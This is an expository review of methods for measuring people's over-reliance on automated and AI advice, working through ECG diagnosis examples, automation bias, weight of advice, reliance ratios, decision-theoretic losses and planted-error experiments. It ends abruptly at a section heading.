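# Measuring over-reliance on automated advice and telling lasting from momentary deference

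## What over-reliance is, and what it means for deference to last

Over-reliance on automated advice means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or letting the machine make a decision that people should have made themselves. The advice may come from a cockpit warning system, a program that reads heart tracings, or a chatbot. Engineers and psychologists were writing about the problem in aircraft and industrial plants by the early 1980s, and a large literature on over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) has appeared since about 2020. Most of this research observes people while they have the advice in front of them. Whether their own judgement is different once the advice is gone is a separate and harder question.

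Primary care centres in southern Sweden, for example, record electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, on equipment with a built-in program that suggests a diagnosis. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, reread 988 ECGs from the first half of 2016 on which the program had reported one of those two rhythm disorders. The program was wrong on 89. The physician's own interpretation was on record for 77 of these, and physicians had corrected the program in 41 cases and accepted its mistake in 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause bleeding, for a condition they did not have.

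Any one of those 36 acceptances could have several explanations. The physician may never have been able to tell a few extra heartbeats from fibrillation, since some of the program's errors were hard to spot. The physician may instead read ECGs well but have glanced at the suggested diagnosis and accepted it. Or years of suggested diagnoses may have weakened a skill the physician once had. The patient's record looks the same in every case. To show that the physician's own judgement had changed, researchers would have to give the physician new tracings with the program switched off, compare the readings with those of similar physicians who had never used the program, and repeat the test some weeks later.

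In an older randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, which Lindow and colleagues summarise, hospital residents read some ECGs with a computer's diagnosis and others without it. When the computer was right, residents gave the correct reading 68% of the time with its diagnosis and 53% without. When it was wrong, they were correct 48% of the time with the diagnosis and 57% without, so seeing a wrong diagnosis lowered their accuracy by nine percentage points. These results show an immediate effect, but not how the same residents would read ECGs a month later.

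### Reliance and trust

Reliance is following or using a machine's advice. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the machine. Trust influences reliance, but a person can easily have one without the other. A physician may doubt an ECG program and still sign off on its diagnosis because the waiting room is full. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) include saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, add that trust is a broad impression of a system, while reliance happens case by case. A high trust score therefore does not show whether the person followed the advice when it was right.

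Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance avoids both. Suppose a program is right on 95 tracings in 100 and a physician accepts every diagnosis. The physician will be right 95% of the time, probably more often than without help. Raees and Papangelis would still not count this as appropriate reliance, because the physician is complying without telling good advice from bad.

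### From control rooms to chatbots

The early worry was about the long-run effect on skill. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where automatic controllers did the routine work and a human operator stood by for trouble. She pointed out that manual skills deteriorate without use, and so does the ability to recall knowledge quickly. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, yet has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge suspected that existing automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. She also considered computers that advise the operator instead of acting for him, and thought that an operator who follows their instructions gets no practice in working the problem out.

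In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists working with NASA, studied what they called automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes two kinds of error that this bias produces. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as the Swedish physicians did. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a program reads a fibrillating heart as normal and the physician does too. In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that announced events on the instruments. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Over all 100 events, though, the aided students did better, with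 about 89 correct responses against 84. An aid can be worth having even if it causes new errors, so a rise in overall accuracy doesn't prove that people are relying on it well.

Automation bias requires that contrary evidence be available. A pilot who follows a faulty instruction is not showing automation bias if nothing on the panel contradicts it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) build on this requirement to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the person never looks at the contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person sees it but follows the machine anyway, treating the machine as the higher authority. They regard the weak form as something like negligence and call only the strong form deference. Most experimenters use the word more loosely, for any following of wrong advice, and they cannot tell the two forms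 apart if they record only the final answer.

Parasuraman and Riley introduced the field's other standard terms in 1997: "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for neglect of it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. In their example of misuse, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. On misuse, the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

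People made the same errors when they used chatbots for open-ended work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions offered to half of the physicians. That group averaged 73.3% on a scale of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The result resembles the Swedish case, though with a newer machine, and the trial again measured only the answers people gave while they had the advice. Bainbridge's question about what years of such work do to a person needs a different kind of study.

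### First answer, advice, final answer

Much of the laboratory work borrows a design called the judge–advisor system from psychological research on advice between people. The "judge" makes the final decision, and the "advisor" only offers a view. Usually, the judge studies a case and commits to a first answer, then sees the advice and gives a final answer.

A first answer, given before the advice, helps researchers separate influence from coincidence. If a physician and a program both say "flutter", the physician may have followed the program or may have thought so all along. A physician who first wrote "normal" and then changed to "flutter" clearly moved toward the advice. Researchers can count how often people switch or, for numerical answers, calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from the first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between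 the two. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used successive steps; a few presented the case and the advice together.

Asking people to commit to an answer first is itself a known remedy for over-reliance, so laboratory studies that use this design may understate over-reliance in a clinic where the diagnosis arrives with the tracing. The design also fits chatbot conversations poorly. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a long exchange has no single moment at which advice arrives, that a reply can mix correct and incorrect statements, and that the system may influence how a person frames the question well before it recommends anything.

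A plainer limitation for studying lasting effects is that the judge gives the final answer with the advice still in view. A judge who is convinced by the advice and one who is only going along with it will give the same answer. Researchers studying conformity between people faced this problem decades earlier. Telling the two judges apart takes at least one more step, in which they answer a new case without advice.

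### Single failures, patterns and the passage of time

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance from overdependence, though everyday speech treats them as the same. Over-reliance is a failure of judgement in a particular instance, as when a programmer accepts generated code that contains a security hole. Overdependence is a pattern over time, in which a person keeps substituting the system for their own judgement and learning. Each can contribute to the other, but each can also occur alone. One programmer may accept flawed code once and never again. Another may hand over every small task for a year and happen to receive only sound code. The second programmer makes no commission error but loses the practice that writing code would have given.

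Other papers define these terms differently. *Brainrot* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for excessive delegation at the expense of one's own capabilities, which is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues mean by overdependence. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, treats dependence as a practical adaptation to a useful tool, distinct from both over-reliance and addiction. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that the usual threshold, a user accepting a wrong answer, fails when a lonely person talks to a chatbot every evening, because there is no wrong answer to identify. The paper proposes looking instead for use that is compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. Two papers that report on "over-reliance" may therefore be measuring quite different things.

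Neither of Ibrahim's two terms specifies how long an effect on judgement lasts. To address duration, it helps to distinguish four outcomes in the earlier example of the physician with the ECG program.

- **Momentary deference.** The physician accepts the program's wrong diagnosis while it is displayed. With the program off, the same physician reads tracings just as well as a comparable colleague who never had it.
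- **Carry-over.** With the program off, the physician's readings do differ from the colleague's, but the test takes place in the same session, perhaps ten minutes after the last piece of advice.
- **Lasting change.** The difference is still there after a stated delay, such as a month. The length of the delay matters, because a difference that survives a day may not survive a season.
- **Habit of deferring.** Whenever the program is available the physician consults it or follows it, and goes on doing so, even if unaided reading is as good as ever.

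A habit of deferring is the kind of deference most easily mistaken for something else. A physician can defer every working day for ten years, even if each instance is momentary. If researchers find after six months that people still follow the program, that is evidence of a continuing habit, but it doesn't show how those people judge without the program.

The colleague who never had the program matters as much as the delay. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, ask how to tell whether a person has changed or only lacks the tool. Almost anyone does worse when a good tool is taken away, as an accountant does without a spreadsheet, and the drop is no sign that using the tool did harm. Comparing people with their own earlier scores is not enough either, because they would have changed anyway through practice and experience. They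 need to be compared with people who spent the same period differently. A removal test does this by having people who had assistance work without it alongside people who never had it.

### What may have changed

Suppose the difference is real and lasts. It could still lie in any of several places, and they call for different tests.

The lasting effect may be a belief about one patient. The physician now thinks that the patient has atrial fibrillation, and Lindow and colleagues remark that a diagnosis tends to stay with a patient and affect later care. The physician's ability to read the next patient's ECG may be unchanged.

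A changed decision rule affects more cases, since it also applies to patients whom neither the physician nor the program has seen yet. More than half of the Swedish errors came from extra heartbeats that made the rhythm irregular. A physician who learned from the program to read any irregular rhythm as fibrillation would keep making that mistake without the program. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss a similar result from an experiment, in which medical trainees reproduced an AI system's systematic bias in later decisions they made unaided.

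Bainbridge was concerned with skill. Deskilling, in the strict sense, is the loss through disuse of an ability that a person once had. A trainee who has always worked with the program may read ECGs as badly as someone who has lost the skill, but because they never learned it, and we can't tell the two cases apart from a single test score.

Relying on an AI assistant may also make people less willing to make an effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that after 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people persisted less and performed worse on their own. Someone who could still solve a problem but gives up early gets the same low score as someone who cannot solve it, but the two would need different remedies and probably different amounts of time to recover.

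These things can change independently, or even in opposite directions. The trainees who learned the system's bias also learned something useful from it, and were slightly more accurate, when working unaided, on the kind of case that the system had got right.

For the same reason, lasting agreement with advice is not in itself a loss of independence, because good advice can teach. If the program keeps pointing out flutter correctly, an attentive physician may learn to see it unprompted, and a month later the two will agree because both are right. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite one study in which people wrote better unaided after practising with AI, and another in which a corrective dialogue with an AI reduced misconceptions about psychology more than a neutral conversation did, with the advantage still present two months later. It would be odd to describe those people as deferring. Cases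 where the program is wrong can separate learning from deference, since a physician who has learned what flutter looks like will disagree with the program, while one who has only adopted its verdicts will repeat them. A follow-up that tests people only on cases where the advice was sound cannot make this distinction.

### Short sessions and long claims

Little of the existing evidence comes from studies built this way. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, describes the resulting asymmetry between short-term evidence and long-term claims. Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, and researchers measure accuracy, reliance and trust calibration (how closely trust matches the system's actual reliability) immediately after people use the system. Such measurements cannot show whether an effect persists. De Jong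 focuses on remedies, such as prompts that make people think before they see the advice. These reduce over-reliance during the session, but it is unknown whether they preserve expertise over years. De Jong raises the possibility that professionals who reflect only when prompted will not have the habit of reflection once the tool is gone.

Longer studies do not by themselves close the gap. De Jong lists several that followed people over repeated tasks, including work with logistics experts who came to trust a planning system while recognising its faults. These studies measure whether people rely on the system appropriately over time, not whether they can still reason without it.

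The asymmetry weakens alarming claims as much as reassuring ones. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* warns that AI could erode human capabilities if the effects of 15 minutes of use accumulate with sustained use, but its experiments do not establish that they do. Medicine has better records than most fields, but when *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of physicians who use AI, it found that the evidence of harm from relying on AI came from single studies or from designs with serious limits. That evidence did not establish how large the harm is or how long it lasts.

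## Measures computed from people's choices

Researchers can compute how far a person relied on advice by using the person's first answer, the advice, and the answer the person gave after seeing it. They use several formulas, which can give very different impressions of the same behaviour. In an invented example, a physician decides whether the heart is fibrillating in each of 100 tracings, sees a program's verdict, and decides again. The physician's first answers are right on 60 tracings, and the program is right on 70.

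| First answer | Program's advice | Tracings | Physician switches | Physician keeps first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 | 9 |

The physician finishes with 74 right answers (45 + 20 + 9), more than either the physician or the program managed alone.

Final accuracy is the most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. But it measures only how good the decisions were, and people can reach the same accuracy by using advice in quite different ways. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, sort decisions by whether the person followed or overrode the advice, and whether that was correct. Final accuracy is the sum of correct following and correct overriding, which is 65 + 9 for the first physician.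 Suppose a second physician overrides the same program 24 times instead of 14, rightly on 14 tracings and wrongly on 10. This physician also gets 74 right. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would miss that the second physician overrides the program far more often.

### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final answers that match the advice / all decisions

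The physician in the table ends up agreeing with the program on 86 tracings, so the rate is 86%. But the two already agreed on 60 of them before the program's verdict appeared, so a physician who never looked at the verdict would still score 60%.

Real studies have the same problem. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four studies in which clinicians made diagnoses, saw an AI's opinion and then decided again. Radiologists reading knee scans gave a final answer that agreed with the AI in 71% of cases, and orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays did so in 72%. But the radiologists had changed an answer to match the AI in only 3% of cases, compared with 19% for the orthopaedists. Someone who measured only agreement would conclude that the two groups relied on the AI about equally.

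The switch fraction leaves out the cases in which the person and the machine agreed from the start:

switch fraction = switches to the advice / cases of initial disagreement

The physician and the program disagreed at first on 40 tracings, and the physician switched on 26 of them, or 65%. This measure is flawed because it counts good and bad switches alike. Another physician might switch on 11 of the 25 tracings where the program was right and on all 15 where it was wrong. This physician would also score 65% but would finish with 56 right answers, four fewer than without the program.

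Five of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed partly address this problem by measuring the accuracy of final answers only in cases where the person initially disagreed with the advice. The first physician scores 72.5% (29 of 40) and the second 27.5%. This measure still combines two abilities, accepting good advice and resisting bad advice, in one number.

Switch fractions also depend on the denominator. Campagner and colleagues report that clinicians switched to the AI's answer for 7% of all the recommendations they saw. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, draw on the same set of studies and report that clinicians switched in 28% of disagreements. The AI contradicted the clinician's first opinion in 27% of cases, so 28% of disagreements is about 8% of all cases, and the two figures describe much the same behaviour.

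### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, people can move part of the way toward the advice, and researchers can measure how far they go:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a nurse estimates a heart rate at 60 beats a minute, a device suggests 80, and the nurse settles on 75. The nurse has moved 15 of the 20 beats toward the advice, so the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it entirely, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. Campagner and colleagues print the formula with absolute values, which removes the minus sign. A nurse who reacted to the device by dropping from 60 to 45 would then also score 0.75, so it matters which version a study used.

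If the device had also suggested 60, the weight would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. Advice very close to the first answer can also make the weight misleadingly large. If the device suggests 61 and the nurse ends at 62, the weight is 2, though the nurse's answer has changed by only 2.

Researchers have to leave out cases where the advice equals the first answer, but the advice may still have affected people in those cases. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports that people can use advice even when they give it zero weight. The closer the advice was to their first opinion, the more confident it made them in their final one. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* argues more broadly that an estimate is only a person's best guess, and that the person also has some view of how likely other answers are. The paper proposes measuring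 how advice shifts that whole distribution. A follow-up study of lasting effects that recorded only best guesses would miss people who came away with the same estimate but much less doubt about it.

Like the other measures, weight of advice does not measure whether people were right to move toward the advice. Averaging the weights can also hide differences between people. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) notes that average weights are commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, which is usually taken to mean that people give their own opinion more weight than the advice. But the weights in a typical study cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. An average of 0.25 could come from a group in which everyone moves a quarter of the way toward the advice, or from one in which three people in four ignore it and the fourth copies it.

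Himmelstein and Budescu model advice-taking in two stages. People first choose whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move. Himmelstein and Budescu used the model to reanalyse an earlier experiment in which people had given more weight to advice from an algorithm. They found that the extra weight came from people being more likely to adopt the algorithm's number outright, not from compromisers moving further.

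The number of people in each group varies a good deal. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the same kind of model to more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. An average weight is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also publish the distribution behind it.

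### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

To separate good switches from bad ones, researchers need to know who was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, take the cases of initial disagreement and calculate one ratio for those where the AI was right and another for those where the person was:

relative AI reliance = correct switches / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

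relative self-reliance = correct holds / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

For the physician in the table, relative AI reliance is 20/25, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 9/15, or 60%. Someone who accepted every verdict would score 100% and 0%, and someone who ignored them all would score 0% and 100%. The physician who switched on 11 good verdicts and 15 bad ones has the same switch fraction as the one in the table but scores 44% and 0%.

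Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the advice because, if the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. They also show that a person improves on the AI only if the errors they prevent by holding firm outnumber the good advice they reject. Here the physician prevents nine errors and rejects five good verdicts, a net gain of four over the program's 70.

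Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on 200 people recruited online, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on half. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. The researchers take the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree.

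The same figures suggest something else when converted to switching rates. People switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time, so they kept their first answer in roughly seven disagreements out of ten, whether they or the AI was right. They may have had little to go on, because the task was hard and only 55.5% of their first answers were right. A second group, which also saw highlighting on the words that had driven the AI's verdict, switched to right advice about 39% of the time and to wrong advice about 31% of the time. This looks more like telling right advice from wrong, though the rise in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant. High self-reliance can be stubbornness, and researchers need to look at both ratios together to tell whether it is.

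The ratios are also computed from few cases. Each person in this experiment saw eight reviews with wrong advice and was initially right on perhaps four of them, so one extra switch could change that person's relative self-reliance by 25 percentage points. A skilled reader also makes fewer initial mistakes than a novice, probably on harder cases, so their scores are based on different sets of reviews.

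Schemmer and colleagues suspect that the highlighting worked by teaching people something about fake reviews. They suggest testing this by having people judge some cases alone before working with the AI and more alone afterwards, and treating any improvement as learning. Without this test, higher relative AI reliance could mean that people learned something or that they found the AI more persuasive.

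### Following too often, or on the wrong occasions

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often a person follows an AI's advice from how well the person chooses when to follow it. This distinction resolves a contradiction in the evidence. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests that they follow it too seldom, but researchers often find that most of the individual errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too often.

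They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. For the physician in the table, this equals the switch fraction, 65%. They then compare the person's score with that of an ideally rational decision-maker in the same position. The example works out as follows, with one point for each right answer.

| Quantity | What it is | Score |
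|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | The better of always following the program and never following it | 70 |
| Observed performance | What the physician achieved | 74 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | The best possible score for someone who follows the program as often as the physician does | 84 |
| Rational benchmark | The best possible score from choosing case by case | 85 |

A decision-maker reaches the rational benchmark by siding with the program on exactly the 25 disagreements where it is right and with the physician on the other 15. These 40 right answers, added to the 45 cases where both were right, give a score of 85. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 25 in 40, or 62.5%, and the physician, at 65%, relies on the program slightly too much. The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score possible at the physician's level of reliance. Someone who has to follow the program 26 times must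 follow it at least once when it is wrong, so the best possible score is 84.

The distance from the baseline to the rational benchmark, 15 points, is the most that combining the physician and the program could add. Guo and colleagues express the two kinds of loss as fractions of it:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / 15 = 1/15, or 0.07

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − observed performance) / 15 = 10/15, or 0.67

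The physician follows the program about as often as a rational person would, but loses most of the possible gain by following it on the wrong tracings. Telling this physician to be more sceptical in general would therefore achieve little. The distinction between how often people follow advice and how well they choose when to follow it is similar to the one in signal detection theory between readiness to report a signal and ability to tell signal from noise.

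Guo and colleagues measure both losses in points because the wrong reliance level is sometimes harmless. For example, if the person and the AI are both guessing, every reliance level scores the same. The points can also reflect the stakes, so that a missed fibrillation loses more points than a false alarm.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from showing the AI's explanations and suspected that explanations made people over-rely. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of their overall loss was discrimination loss. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews,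 the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained almost nothing by considering their answers. Such an experiment can hardly show whether people and AI complement each other.

Campagner and colleagues object that Guo's definition covers adopting the AI's answer but not rejecting it when it is wrong. This is a fair criticism of the reliance level alone, but in the full framework a failure to reject wrong advice appears as discrimination loss.

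It is harder to decide how good the rational decision-maker should be. The benchmark of 85 assumes someone who can always tell which side is right in a disagreement, and perhaps nobody could do that from the tracing. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper bound because it assumes the decision-maker knows the answers in advance. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and let the decision-maker learn only which side tends to be right in each group.

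Suppose the program is right in 20 of the 22 disagreements over noisy tracings, but in only 5 of the 18 over clear ones. A rational person who knew this would follow it on the noisy tracings, ignore it on the clear ones, and score 78. The physician's score of 74 would then represent half of the possible gain, compared with about a quarter when measured against the upper bound. Guo and colleagues used the upper bound for the three experiments and confirmed their conclusions with the grouped version.

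### Eight patterns and the influence of AI on clinicians

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Cabitza and colleagues call these reliance patterns and write each as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 100, for example, the person starts out right, receives wrong advice and ends up wrong. Researchers can calculate most of the measures described so far for right-or-wrong answers by counting patterns, but Raees and Papangelis show that researchers label the patterns differently.

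| Pattern | Count in the example | Traditional label | Schemmer and colleagues | Campagner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 15 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| 001 | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 010 | 5 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 011 | 20 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
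| 100 | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| 101 | 9 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 110 | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 111 | 45 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The choice of labels can change the reported rate of over-reliance. Under the traditional labels, the physician over-relied on the program in 21 of the 30 tracings where it was wrong, or 70%. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the six cases in which the physician gave up a right answer to follow the program, which is 6 of 15, or 40%. Campagner and colleagues also use "over-reliance" for some cases in which a person who started out wrong followed right advice.

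The patterns also lose information when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a heart is beating normally, the physician diagnoses flutter, the program outputs fibrillation, and the physician switches to fibrillation. The program has clearly influenced the physician, but the pattern is 000, the same as if both had answered fibrillation throughout.

Cabitza and colleagues used the patterns to pool results from more than 300 clinicians who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, ECGs and endoscopy videos. The odds that clinicians would give up a right answer for wrong advice (pattern 100, which the researchers call misuse) were about a fifth of the odds that they would keep it. When the clinicians were wrong and the AI was right, the odds were about two to one that they would keep the wrong answer (pattern 010, or disuse) rather than correct it. A second pair of pooled figures points the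 same way, so on this evidence the clinicians' main problem was ignoring good advice.

The same paper offers a single score for appropriate reliance:

appropriate reliance = (011 + 101 + 001 + 111 with confidence up + 000 with confidence down) / all cases

The pooled score was 0.28, which Cabitza and colleagues class as poor. The confidence terms are meant to detect an effect of advice when the answer stayed the same, but they make the score hard to interpret. If the physician in the example had resolved all 40 disagreements correctly, with no change in confidence on the other 60 tracings, the score would be only 0.40, although nobody could have used the program's verdicts better. A clinician who starts out right and completely confident cannot become more confident, and therefore loses a point each time the AI agrees.

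The score also depends on how researchers handle the data. For what appears to be the same ECG study, with 21 participants and 20 tracings, Cabitza and colleagues report 0.17, while Campagner and colleagues report 0.52. The descriptions do not mention confidence ratings, so the two papers may differ in how they treat cases of agreement.

Campagner and colleagues add measures of what they call influence, meaning the AI's capacity to change the user's mind. They apply them to the four groups of clinicians, a total of 330 by their count, although the samples they describe add up to 314. Their influence index compares agreement with the AI before and after the advice, with both figures corrected for chance:

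influence index = chance-corrected agreement of final answers with the AI − chance-corrected agreement of first answers with the AI

In the example, the physician's agreement with the program rises from 60% to 86%. If two people guessing at random would agree half the time, the chance-corrected figures are 0.20 and 0.72, and the index is 0.52.

Among the clinicians, the index was 0.27 for X-rays, 0.18 for ECGs, 0.13 for endoscopy and zero for knee scans. The knee-scan result confirms that the radiologists' 71% agreement with the AI had little to do with its advice. The exact figure of zero is doubtful, because every subgroup of those radiologists had a positive index, between 0.03 and 0.18. The X-ray figure comes from only seven orthopaedists reading 12 images each. The index counts moves toward both right and wrong advice.

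To account for correctness, Campagner and colleagues compute "appropriate influence", which is how far the appropriate reliance score exceeds chance. It was below zero in three of the four studies, including the X-ray study, where the AI's advice improved the clinicians' accuracy more than in any of the others. The measure is probably flawed, since it puts the group that gained most below chance, and the confidence terms are the most likely cause.

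The name "influence" is too strong for the data. The clinicians gave their final answers with the AI's advice in front of them or just after seeing it, so the index cannot show whether the advice persuaded them or they merely went along with it.

### What asking for a first answer changes

All of these clinicians gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which may partly explain why they ignored so much good advice. People tend to anchor on an answer they have already given. Schemmer and colleagues think this could explain why relative AI reliance was so low in their own experiment, and they describe their ratios as an approximation of people's real behavior.

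The bias could also run the other way. Someone who knows that advice is coming may not think hard and may offer a rough guess, which is easy to give up later. The switch fraction would then exaggerate how much the advice had overridden the person's real judgement. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task and on what people expect.

One of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed directly tested the effect of answering before seeing the advice. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. One group saw the AI's prediction with the defendant's profile, while the other made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. There was no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in rates of false alarms and misses. This is mildly reassuring, but groups with the same accuracy can still differ in how often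 they follow advice, as the two physicians with 74 right answers did.

Schoeffer and colleagues prefer not to ask for a first answer, since many real decisions do not include one. Without it, researchers cannot calculate the switch fraction, the weight of advice or Schemmer's two ratios, because all of them depend on what the person thought before seeing the advice.

There are a few ways to estimate what a person would have answered without advice. Guo and colleagues describe a design in which people judge a batch of cases alone, then judge the same batch again with the AI. This puts some time between the first answer and the advice, though people may remember what they said. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a statistical model on the answers of unaided people and using it to predict each participant's unaided answer. A simpler method is to compare people who saw the advice with people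 who did not, as in the older trial with hospital residents reading ECGs. This leaves the task undisturbed and gives a fair estimate of the average effect, but it cannot show which residents the advice misled.

### Why the measures fail in open conversation

Most of the measures described so far need a first answer and a single piece of advice, and many also need a known correct answer. Conversations with a chatbot often lack all three. In a long exchange, the advice does not arrive all at once. A physician who discusses a puzzling tracing over ten messages may form an opinion only along the way, which leaves no first answer to compare with the last.

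The chatbot's replies are also hard to score as right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may rely on a single word, a sentence or the general direction of a reply while rejecting the rest. In their example, a user is choosing between options A and B. A conventional program would recommend one. A chatbot may argue for both, or it may recommend A for reasons the user finds convincing, and the user then picks B anyway. It is unclear whether this user relied on the chatbot. And when people ask about a career or a relationship, there may be no correct answer to check the reply against.

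For writing and programming, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the chatbot's output ends up in the user's work. One such measure divides edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, by the length of the text. Others compare the meaning of sentences or paragraphs. In a long exchange, researchers could track these measures from message to message to see whether an early suggestion still shapes what the user does later.

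However, small edits can matter a great deal. If the chatbot writes "The tracing shows fibrillation" and the physician changes it to "The tracing shows no fibrillation", the edit distance is 0.2, because one of the five words is new. That looks like heavy reliance, but the physician has rejected the conclusion. Overlap in wording also has the same weakness as the agreement rate, since users might have written some of the same words anyway.

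When a question has no correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcome. Reliance is appropriate if the user relied on the chatbot and achieved what they wanted, and it is over-reliance if they relied on it and did not. It is under-reliance if the user failed without the chatbot but would have succeeded by relying on it. They want researchers to measure the outcome at a suitable time, which might be days or weeks later for planning or personal advice.

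Judging over-reliance by outcomes makes the idea usable for questions about careers or relationships, but it also makes the measure depend partly on luck. A person who follows sensible advice about a job and is then laid off would count as having over-relied. Under-reliance is even harder to establish, because researchers cannot observe what would have happened to the same person with the chatbot's help and could only estimate it by comparing groups.

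Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend recording whether people open the sources that a chatbot cites or ask follow-up questions. Researchers can use these records without collecting people's answers before they see the advice or knowing the correct answer. Users who accept most of what a chatbot writes and rarely check it may be over-relying on it, even if its answers have been right so far.

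## Experiments that plant errors in the advice

A good system seldom fails, so watching people use it at work shows little about how they respond when it does. Experimenters therefore write a set of cases with known answers and give one group an aid that is right on most of them. On a few cases chosen beforehand, they make the aid give a wrong recommendation or fail to flag a problem. They usually warn people that the aid is imperfect and leave enough other information in view for people to find the right answer if they check. A control group works through the same cases with no aid.

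The control group matters because people also make mistakes without machines. Suppose physicians miss 30 of 100 fibrillating tracings after a program has reported a normal rhythm, and physicians without the program miss 25 of the same tracings. The program can account for only five of the 30 misses. The quantity of interest is a difference:

automation bias = error rate with wrong advice − error rate on the same cases with no aid

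### The flight simulator experiment

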